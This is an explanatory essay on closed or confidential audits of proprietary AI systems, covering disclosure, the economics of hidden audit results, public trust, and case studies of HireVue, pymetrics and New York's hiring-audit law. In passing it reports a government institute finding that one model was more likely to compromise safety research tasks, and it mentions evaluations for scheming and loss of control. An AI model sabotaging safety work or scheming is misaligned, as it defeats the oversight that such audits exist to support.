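# Closed audits of proprietary AI systems: public trust, disclosure and oversight of auditors

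## What is an AI audit, and when is it closed?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated claims or criteria, and it ends in a conclusion. A hospital might want to know whether a diagnostic program meets the error rate its maker advertises, and a regulator might want to know whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Many companies keep the workings of such systems secret, so an outsider usually needs the company's permission to examine one properly, and that permission often limits what the outsider may say afterwards. An audit is closed when its existence, scope, methods, evidence or findings are wholly or largely hidden from the public.

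The vocabulary of AI auditing comes from older kinds of inspection. The International Organization for Standardization's general standard, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give auditors of the most capable AI systems two tasks. Auditors verify the company's claims about safety and security, and they also assess its systems and practices against outside standards. The second task matters because a company's claims can contain so little that verifying them is uninformative, as in the paper's example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

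An evaluation is a broader category than an audit and covers any test or analysis of what a system does. Finding that a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose in 3% of its answers is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit once somebody sets a limit on wrong doses and then rules on whether the chatbot passed. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) advises evaluators to set that limit before they run the test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) emphasizes the ruling, since people who rely on an audit need an outcome they can act on.

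Hardly anyone keeps to these distinctions. Bogen found people using "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover all three. Strictly speaking, much of the outside work on leading models is only evaluation because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the criteria for passing or failing often remain implicit. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published in Scientific American the same month as the CDT report, reported that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

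### Who does the checking

Auditors traditionally classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the developer checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when a hospital group inspects a software company before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, an outside body does the checking.

Sources disagree on how to classify an accounting firm that a developer hires to examine its model. *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, from the American standards institute ANSI, counts consultants who act on a company's behalf and for its own purposes as first-party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls hired contractors second-party and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. Most writing on AI policy would call the same firm a third party. This wider usage is more practical here, because a company that opens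 private files to an outsider will nearly always want a contract first. A third-party auditor here means one that neither built the system nor uses it.

Bogen judges an auditor's independence by whether the developer controls which systems the auditor examines, what questions it may ask, and how much of what it finds is made public. An outside firm can do badly on all three. Internal audits start from a worse position. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to find them credible, partly because the results are rarely shared outside the company.

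Several kinds of organization do third-party work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), began under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, with outside investors and a product arm (Apollo Research, 2026).

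Consultancies sell audits as a service, including the "big four" accounting firms and smaller specialists. Certification bodies offer narrower assessments, such as certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A company could hold this certificate and still release a model that fails a particular safety test. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then addressed.

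Journalists and academics also audit AI systems, often without asking the developer. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and reported racial bias.

### What "proprietary" hides, and why it matters

The most closely guarded part of a proprietary model is usually its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the owner's safeguards. Companies also tend to withhold the training data, the source code around the model and the results of their own tests. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor might need non-public material well beyond the technical, including usage logs, incident reports, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. An auditor checking whether managers overruled a safety team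 to meet a launch date would learn more from the emails than from the weights.

Some of this secrecy is meant to protect the public rather than the company's commercial interests. For instance, developers leave out details of how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, because those details could help that person. But outsiders can't tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

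Few people mind secrecy about a film recommender, but other AI systems can do more serious harm. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes many uses in employment, healthcare and law enforcement as high-risk. Verma and colleagues explain that these systems can affect people's career opportunities, health and individual freedom. The people affected seldom chose the system. For example, a job applicant cannot choose a fairer screening program, and a defendant cannot refuse a risk score.

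Frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, pose different risks. A single frontier model underlies thousands of other products, so a fault in it can spread to them. Attackers can also use its abilities, especially for cyberattacks, and some of the riskiest versions may run only inside the company, where customers cannot test them.

### Two kinds of opacity

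An audit can involve two kinds of secrecy. The company may withhold information from the auditor, and the company or the auditor may withhold information from everyone else. These are separate problems with separate remedies, though people often call both "lack of transparency".

An auditor's access limits how good the audit can be. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators of frontier models mostly sent queries through an interface and read the replies, and rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internal workings. Their proposed AI Assurance Levels grade audits partly by how much more access than this the auditor has. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need people to talk to, and that a million documents can leave them as stuck as none at all. Plans for embedded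 evaluators address this need by having them work inside a company with something like an employee's access.

Outsiders can learn less from an audit, even a good one, when parts of it are withheld from the public. Evaluations of AI models almost always run under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case, and Brundage and colleagues report that regulators and the public rarely see the terms, including those on publication.

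Either kind of closure can occur without the other. A graduate student who tests a system through an ordinary paid account and publishes every prompt and reply sees very little of it but hides nothing from the public. A firm might instead spend three months examining a company's internal records and publish only the word "satisfactory". Giving auditors more access can even reduce what they disclose, since a company that opens its files will usually want a nondisclosure agreement in return. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of a report by Anthropic, the evaluators had read five passages missing from the public version. They soften the problem by trying to indicate wherever nonpublic evidence shaped their conclusions, so that readers know where they are taking METR's word for it.

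### System cards and risk reports

Much of what the public hears about outside testing of frontier models comes from documents the developers write. A system card is a technical report that a company publishes about a model, usually at release, describing its abilities, limitations and safeguards and the tests it went through. Brundage and colleagues liken it to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an auditor checks.

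A system card can include an outsider's results, but the company writes the card and decides how to present them. Anthropic's 2026 card for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models included the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, criticised the card for reporting this and other declines in safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

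A risk report has a broader scope. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and must set out its reasoning on whether the models' benefits justify the danger they pose. It may redact passages for reasons including proprietary information, public safety and personal privacy, but it undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists. For example, the contents page of its first report, from February 2026, lists one appendix only as redacted. Evaluators also use the term. METR's *Why donate?* describes METR's own "Frontier Risk Report", a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so it helps to check who wrote a risk report when deciding how far to rely on it.

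### Five things a company can withhold

The most basic thing a developer can disclose or withhold is the fact that an audit took place. Some developers disclose this only in part. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments of its models without naming the assessors, and Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders typically cannot tell whether those assessors are free to discuss the work.

To interpret a verdict, readers also need to know the audit's scope, meaning which version of the system the auditor examined, in what setting, over what period, and against which criteria.

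Evaluators of frontier models often do not fully document their methods, such as the private prompts and particular settings they use, which makes it nearly impossible for anyone else to repeat the test. Companies' own tests have the same weakness, and Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card.

The evidence is the raw material, such as transcripts, logs, test records and interview notes. The findings come last, and a company can suppress them, publish them in full, or summarize them in a sentence of its choosing.

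An invented case shows the difference each of these makes. A company sells hospitals a triage program that uses an emergency patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes to determine whether the patient can wait. The company hires an outside firm to audit the program against two limits: it may send no more than 2% of true emergencies to the waiting room overall, and no more than 3% in any age group. The auditor runs the program on the records of 1,000 past emergencies. The program misses 14 of them, or 1.4%, which is within the overall limit. But 9 of the 14 are among the 150 patients over 80, a miss rate of 6%, which is twice the age-group limit.

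An 84-year-old woman with chest pain now arrives at a hospital that uses the program.

If the company has released nothing, she cannot tell the program from one that nobody ever checked. She might still benefit, because the company may have read the report and fixed the fault, but she cannot tell whether it did that or set the report aside and kept selling the program.

Suppose the company announces only that an independent firm has audited the program. She learns that the company was willing to let an outsider examine it, which is slightly useful, but she can't tell whether it passed, since the announcement would be true even if the program had failed both limits.

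If the company also discloses the verdict but not the scope, it can say that the program met its accuracy target in an independent audit. This is also true, since 1.4% is below 2%, but it is probably the worst version for her because she would naturally assume that the result covers people her age. If the company had said nothing, she would at least have remained wary.

If a two-page summary names the auditor, the version of the program, both limits and the result for each, she or her nurse can see that the program does badly with patients over 80 and can ask for a second look. She still depends entirely on the auditor's word, because the methods and evidence remain private. Whether this audit counts as closed is a matter of degree, and much of the disagreement about confidential audits is about whether a summary like this one is enough.

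Publishing the methods lets other people check the auditor's claims on her behalf. She will not read a technical annex, but a doctor at another hospital might, and might notice that the company picked the 1,000 records itself. Or the doctor might notice that the auditor counted a case as a true emergency only if the patient reached intensive care, which leaves out anyone who died in the waiting room.

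A statistician who also had the evidence, meaning the anonymised records and the program's answer for each, could redo the calculations. Nine misses in 150 cases is a small sample, so the true miss rate for patients over 80 could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. Full publication is probably not possible for a medical tool, because detailed records can identify people even without their names. The most open realistic option would be to give approved researchers the records and publish the rest of the audit. The program's weights and code could stay secret at every level of disclosure.

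Even then, her knowledge applies only to the version the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a sound audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. If the hospital has installed an update since the audit, she would also need to know whether anyone has checked the new version.

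## Why would a secret audit weaken trust?

Someone who learns only that a system passed an audit still has to decide how much that result should change their trust in the system. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what that depends on.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose informed people think a system is 70% likely to be safe, and an auditor passes 95% of safe systems and, by mistake, 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 700 would be safe, and 665 of those would pass. Of the 300 unsafe systems, 60 would pass. In total, 725 systems would pass and 665 of them would be safe, so a system that passes is about 92% likely to be safe.

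If the audit is closed, the public might know only that the auditor passes between 5% and 80% of unsafe systems. If the rate is 5%, 15 unsafe systems pass, and a system that passed has a 98% chance of being safe. If the rate is 80%, 240 unsafe systems pass and that chance falls to 73%, which is hardly better than with no audit. Readers can't tell which case applies, because the reported result is "passed" in both.

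Secrecy about rigor doesn't by itself push trust below its starting point, since 73% is still more than 70%. A pass should lower trust only if the auditor passes unsafe systems more often than safe ones, and few auditors can be that bad. A reader who doesn't know where the auditor falls in the range could take the middle, 42.5%, and arrive at 84%.

A secret audit can also mislead readers who assume that the auditor was careful, because they will believe 92% or more when the right figure may be 73%. If the public can't tell auditors apart, it will give every pass the same 84%, even though a pass from the strict auditor deserves 98% and one from the lenient auditor deserves 73%. A company then gets no public credit for hiring the strict auditor. Economists call this the lemons problem. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes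 how sellers of good products who can't distinguish themselves get the same price as sellers of bad ones, who are happy to keep their quality hidden.

An auditor might earn trust through its track record. If many of the systems it passed later failed, people would learn to trust it less. But outsiders can judge that record only if they know which systems the auditor examined and what it concluded. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI assessments rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Their AI Assurance Levels are partly an attempt to tell readers how rigorous an audit was without publishing everything the auditor saw.

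### Buying several audits

Suppose the company quietly buys three audits instead of one, from auditors who work independently and are all as good as the first, and publishes a single pass if it gets any. Nearly all of the 700 safe systems will get at least one pass, but so will 146 of the 300 unsafe ones, because each has three chances to pass. A system with a published pass is now 83% likely to be safe, down from 92%, even though every auditor was honest and competent.

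| Audits bought | Chance that an unsafe system gets at least one pass | Chance that a system with one published pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92% |
| 3 | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% |

The hidden results matter even more than the table suggests. A company that publishes one pass could have withheld two other passes or two failures. The system is more than 99% likely to be safe in the first case and about 4% likely to be safe in the second.

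Shopping around does less damage when people know about it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product but can show the buyer only a few, because the buyer's time is limited. The salesman shows the most favorable ones. The buyer expects this, assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown, and judges the product accordingly. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data exist. Milgrom suggested modeling concealment by making that number something the buyer can't check, but did not pursue the idea.

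This uncertainty also hurts honest companies. If the public thinks a company is equally likely to have bought one audit or three, a published pass justifies 87% confidence. For a company that bought only one, that is five points lower than it would be if the public knew, because people have to allow for what other companies might be doing.

The 83% figure assumes that the three audits are independent. If all the auditors ran the same tests, an unsafe system would tend to pass all of them or none, and buying more audits would gain the company little. A company may also have a good reason for a second audit, such as confirming that it has repaired a fault the first one found. But outsiders cannot distinguish that company from one that left the fault alone and found a more lenient auditor. It is hard to know how often AI companies shop for auditors, because discarded audits leave no public record.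 A public list of the audits a company had commissioned, with dates and system versions, would resolve most of this uncertainty while revealing very little about how the system works.

### What silence means

A company that fails its only audit can try to hide the failure by saying nothing, but under some conditions this can't work.

Grossman describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 and know the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst that fits what they have heard, the seller does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom reached the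 same result and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017) briefly describes a process economists call unraveling. Whoever has the best possible news announces it, to avoid being mistaken for someone with worse news. Whoever has the second-best news can then no longer pass for someone with better news by staying silent, so they announce theirs too, and so on.

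One serious argument against forcing companies to publish audits is that the public can already infer a failure from silence. Suppose everybody knows that the company in the example bought exactly one audit. The company would rush to announce a pass, so if no result appears, the public should conclude that the system failed. Since 35 of the 700 safe systems fail and 240 of the 300 unsafe ones do, the public should put the chance that the system is safe at 13%. Requiring disclosure would then add nothing to a law against lying.

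But the public has to know that there is something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the firm's price but not its future earnings. In the model that Ben-Porath and colleagues take from Dye, a manager has evidence only some of the time and outsiders can't tell when, so a silent manager might be hiding bad news or have no news at all.

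Suppose only half of companies commission an audit. Among 1,000 systems, the silent group contains the 500 that nobody audited and about 138 that failed, and 58% of the group is safe. A company that failed its audit can therefore stay silent and have its system judged 58% likely to be safe, when the audit result would have lowered that estimate to 13%. If only one company in five commissions an audit, the estimate for a silent company is 66%, close to what it was before any audits. Companies that were never audited are also judged slightly less likely to be safe than before, because they are grouped with those that failed.

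A safe company may lack an audit because audits of frontier models are expensive and scarce. Brundage and colleagues count the shortage of qualified auditors among the most urgent problems. If audits were cheap and plentiful, a safe company could buy one, and not having one would start to look suspicious.

A less demanding remedy is for the company to announce each audit before the result is known. If it then said nothing about the result, readers would suspect a bad one, even if nobody published the report. This assumes that readers draw the right inference from silence, which surveys and experiments can test.

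Hiding bad results may also affect what companies choose to build. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe someone who chooses between two projects and wants outsiders to think well of the outcome. One project yields 4 for certain. The other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 3. Outsiders can't see which project was chosen, and the chooser has an even chance of having evidence of the outcome to show them. If outsiders expect the certain project, the chooser can secretly take the gamble, reveal a 6 if there is evidence of it, and say nothing about a 0. Outsiders who are shown nothing go on believing 4, so the gamble is worth 4.5 on average to the chooser. But outsiders come to expect the gamble, and the chooser ends up with an average of 3, which is worse than if hiding results had been impossible.

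By analogy, a developer that can hide a failed audit has some reason to release a riskier system. I would treat this only as a reason for concern, because the model isn't about AI and the chooser in this example cares only about appearances. Ben-Porath and colleagues also find that the temptation to take risks shrinks when an opponent can reveal bad news, and disappears when both sides are equally likely to have evidence. Journalists and academics who test AI systems without permission act somewhat like that opponent, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, but they seldom have as much evidence as the company.

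### When the audit is a ritual

The arithmetic above depends on auditors finding something out. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is less sure that they do. Auditing spread rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, from company accounts into medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability and argues that people came to expect more of audits than audits could deliver. An organization that expects an audit arranges its work to leave the right records, and the auditor checks those records and the system that produced them but may pay little attention to the work itself.

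An AI company might hold a safety meeting before every release and keep careful minutes. An auditor could confirm that all the meetings took place without learning whether anyone in the room had the power to stop a release.

Power's criticism applies to open audits as well as closed ones, since a company can publish a hollow audit, even a long one. When an audit is secret, nobody outside can also tell whether it was hollow or thorough. A ritual can still do some good, because people may run better meetings if they know that someone will read the minutes. Power's thesis also covers so many activities that it predicts little about any particular audit. Critics pressed Power to explain how the effects he described persist and change. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers with a model based on the audit trail, the records that an organization produces for checking.

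People have sometimes mistaken more limited AI testing for an audit. METR tested early versions of leading models in what it called informal pilots, and some people took it to be an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR replied that nobody should consider it to have audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. Not every evaluator would correct such a mistake. CDT warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

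### Evidence that others can dispute

Auditors of the most serious AI risks have nothing comparable to the accounting rules that financial auditors use, which took decades to develop. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this makes secrecy especially harmful. Ajeya Cotra works on METR's investigations but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It appeared in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved. At the time, many people in the industry wanted to slow development and have third parties verify that companies were keeping their commitments.

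Cotra thinks there is not yet enough to verify. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on them. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can.

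Her standard still requires readers to trust that the investigators aren't lying. But readers should not also have to trust the investigators' judgment on a difficult scientific question, because they can look at the evidence and decide for themselves. If the investigators publish only a verdict, readers have to trust both their honesty and their judgment, and trusting their judgment is much harder to justify where experts disagree about what the evidence means.

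She expects three benefits. Rival companies could copy safety methods that work, which is hard now because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Outside scientists could help set standards, and their incentives are different because a catastrophe would hurt them but faster progress would not make them nearly as rich. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. People who can examine an auditor's work have some basis for estimating how often the auditor passes unsafe systems, which is the unknown rate in the Bayes example.

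In practice, investigators can't publish everything. METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included a methods appendix but left out the prompts and code. Cotra, who helped write the report, believes a careful reader could still interpret it about as well as she can, but outside readers are better placed to judge whether she is right.

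Her argument is most convincing where the science is least developed. A bare "passed" would be more informative for the triage program, which had numerical limits to meet, than in a report on whether an AI system might resist human control. Even for the triage program, a reader might want to dispute what the auditor counted as an emergency.

### The case for confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing of AI companies, but they think some of it should stay confidential. They argue that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They note that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who try to break into computer systems at the owner's request. The full audit report could go to the company's board and executives, and in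 some cases to regulators, while the public got a summary or a redacted version.

The clearest reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. An auditor who tests a chatbot's safeguards will find prompts that defeat them, and publishing those prompts before the company has fixed the problem would help attackers. Test questions can also lose their value once they are public, because a developer can train a model on them. These are good reasons to withhold the specific prompts and questions, though the prompts perhaps only need to stay secret until the problem is fixed. But they are poor reasons to withhold the number of prompts that worked, and even worse reasons to hide that the test took place.

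A skeptical reader would sometimes be wrong to treat a gap in an audit report as an admission of a problem, because the company may be protecting trade secrets. To prove that its system is safe, it might have to show rivals how the system works. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2017) notes that full disclosure is rare in capital markets, and the risk of helping competitors is one possible explanation. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory in which managers disclose selectively even though outsiders can verify whatever they announce.

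The word "proprietary" can cover almost anything. Dye's 1985 paper defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure might alter the firm's future earnings. That includes both a new training method and a failed safety audit that would drive customers away. The company has a commercial interest in hiding both, but a competitor could use only the training method.

Third, an engineer who expects to be quoted in public will probably tell an auditor less, and a company that must publish every fault it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Economic theory gives this worry some support. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that people who control what they disclose favor projects that are more likely to produce evidence, because they can show the good results and withhold the bad ones. Compulsory publication removes that advantage and, with it, some of the incentive to test.

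But an auditor can keep interviews confidential and withhold the names of staff while still publishing its findings. Keeping secret who said what encourages candor much more than keeping secret whether the system passed. Requiring audits would also weaken a company's incentive not to look for problems, provided that the company could not control what the auditor examined.

### Placing trust well

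The argument from expertise is that most people could not understand a full audit report. The philosopher Onora O'Neill takes this seriously but does not conclude that the public should be content with less. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to the people who give it only when it is well placed. Investors wrongly trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents wrongly mistrusted the measles vaccine and put children at risk. An audit should therefore help people trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, and O'Neill thinks an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having.

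Opinion polls can't show whether trust is justified. O'Neill cites a 2007 British survey in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures measure attitudes to a whole profession and don't help a patient judge a particular doctor. Similarly, a survey showing that people feel better about AI after hearing the word "audited" would not show that they were right to feel that way.

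Transparency doesn't guarantee well-placed trust. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill argued that it can add to the ways the public can be deceived. Her Gresham lecture describes more ordinary failures, such as institutions publishing reports too turgid and complex for most people to use. When institutions simplify, as with league tables that rank schools by exam passes, they make assumptions that go well beyond the evidence. If a developer released 50,000 pages of test logs, few of the people affected by its system would be better able to judge it.

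O'Neill distinguishes two effects that audits and other systems of accountability can have. An institution may behave better because it expects someone to check, and outsiders may get evidence for deciding whether to trust it. A secret audit can improve behavior, as when the triage company quietly fixes the fault its auditor found, but it doesn't help the patient decide whether to rely on the program. O'Neill warns that a system that improves behavior without giving people usable evidence may undermine trust.

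O'Neill also observes that public trust in Britain and elsewhere generally fell over the decades in which institutions faced increasing accountability. That pattern suggests a link but can't show that the audits were to blame. Scandals could have caused both the extra checking and the loss of trust, and she accepts that malpractice, corruption and incompetence explain some cases.

Usable evidence can be fairly simple. O'Neill's example is a shopper who knows little about computers but can judge the specification, the brand name and the guarantee. She says people deciding whom to trust look for signs of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. For an AI audit, those signs might include who did the audit, who paid for it, what it tested, how many other audits the company had commissioned and what happened in them. A patient could understand this information, and a company could publish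 it without helping a competitor or an attacker.

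## What happened when tools used in hiring, hospitals and courts were checked in private?

### HireVue

In January 2021 HireVue, whose software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and computer games, announced the results of an outside audit of its fairness. Critics soon accused the company of misdescribing the audit, but people who wanted to read the report and check had to agree not to share it.

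HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to do the audit. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's "pre-built" assessments to hire people early in their careers, including from college campuses. The software scores applicants in eight areas, such as problem solving and adaptability, and ranks them. The employer interviews the top applicants in person and rejects the bottom ones, and a human reviewer looks at the rest.

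ORCAA describes the audit as an extended conversation. In April and May 2020 it read HireVue's documentation and asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail and what that would mean for them. They included HireVue staff, a client, and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA did not review HireVue's custom assessments, which can predict how well an applicant would do in a particular job. It also did not examine the algorithms' code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the company had placed no limits on the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affects people.

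Even this fairly light audit found a problem with how the software handled short answers. About 5% of video answers had too little content to score, so the software passed them to a human reviewer. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnic group, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue started scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. ORCAA's report gives no figures on whether those candidates then did better or worse. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which promised fixes were in place.

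The dispute was over ORCAA's conclusion that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". When HireVue (2021) quoted this in its announcement, it replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", so a finding about one kind of assessment read like a finding about all of them. The next sentence of the announcement said that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", because it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. Zuloaga argued in defense that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, since a challenging case can still resemble the usual ones, but readers of the announcement couldn't tell that ORCAA had declined to call it representative.

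Low (2021) reposted an article by a critic who had read the report and thought it did not support HireVue's broad claim. The critic had agreed to the condition in order to download the report, so could not quote it as evidence. HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it had made the report publicly available and had specified in its announcement which scenario the audit covered. Cathy O'Neil, the auditor, said she could not comment, so she could not say whether HireVue had described her work fairly. The report is eight pages long and contains no source code or applicant records, so it is hard to see which trade secret the condition protected.

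HireVue also announced that it had stopped analyzing candidates' faces in new assessments. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the facial analysis a year earlier. HireVue attributed the change to its own research, which found that visual data added little once language analysis had improved. The audit probably had little to do with the decision, because ORCAA's report lists the change as already under way when the audit began.

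### pymetrics

In March 2020 pymetrics, a startup that screens job applicants with psychological games, signed a contract that gave its auditors much more freedom. It agreed to pay Northeastern University $104,465 to audit its fairness checks. The company could have proprietary information removed from a publication, but it could not otherwise edit the text or limit its circulation. It had 30 days to read a draft and, if the findings were bad, to start fixing the problems and have the auditors mention the fixes. The contract and budget are online at Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits*, along with the final report, which has one section redacted.

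Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the university received all the money before it delivered any findings. The auditors saw the source code and the working files from seven client projects, including the full data for one of them. They did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run.

Pymetrics claimed that every model it released met the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. If a tool selects 50% of men, for example, it should select at least 40% of women. The auditors confirmed that the code applied the rule correctly. They then acted as a dishonest client and supplied rigged employee data to see whether a biased model could pass the check. The software caught or corrected the bias every time. But the auditors also found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data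 scientist from skipping the fairness check and releasing a model anyway. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors and pymetrics had also agreed that the audit would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. pymetrics had been interested in looking at combined groups but saw a legal risk. Regulators did not require fairness between such groups, and choosing a less accurate model to achieve it might have given somebody grounds to sue. The auditors also did not investigate whether the games predict who will be good at a job, because they felt unqualified to judge that.

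Wilson and colleagues wrote that pymetrics had passed their audit, meaning that its process reliably enforced one rule for seven broad groups. A tool could pass this audit and still be unfair to Black women or bad at choosing employees. But readers can learn this from the published paper, which lists the audit's exclusions at length. Four pymetrics employees are among the paper's authors, though according to a note, they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

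Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged this audit much more thorough and transparent than HireVue's, but noted that the auditors published no bias statistics for finished models. The company kept its code and data secret, but the public still learned what the auditors had tested, what they had agreed to ignore, and the terms they worked under.

### Local Law 144

HireVue and pymetrics both volunteered to be audited. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the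 city does not approve auditors.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the summary to give the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown. For every category of sex, race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, the summary must also give the number of applicants, the share the tool selected, and the impact ratio. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the share scoring above the median replaces the share selected. Employers can meet these requirements without revealing anything about how the tool works.

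The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. These figures come from an example in the rule:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

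The tool selects men and women at almost the same rate overall. When race and sex are combined, white men have the highest selection rate, and the ratio for Native American women falls just below the four-fifths line. That result is fragile because the group includes only 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

This is the only ratio below 0.8 in that example, and an auditor could leave it out because the rule allows auditors to skip the calculation for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 people in this group are about 0.7% of the 2,571. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio.

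New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires no specific action after an audit, even if the results are bad, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers. Other laws still prohibit discrimination. The law relies on applicants to read the audit summaries, and on embarrassment or the fear of lawsuits to make employers choose fairer tools.

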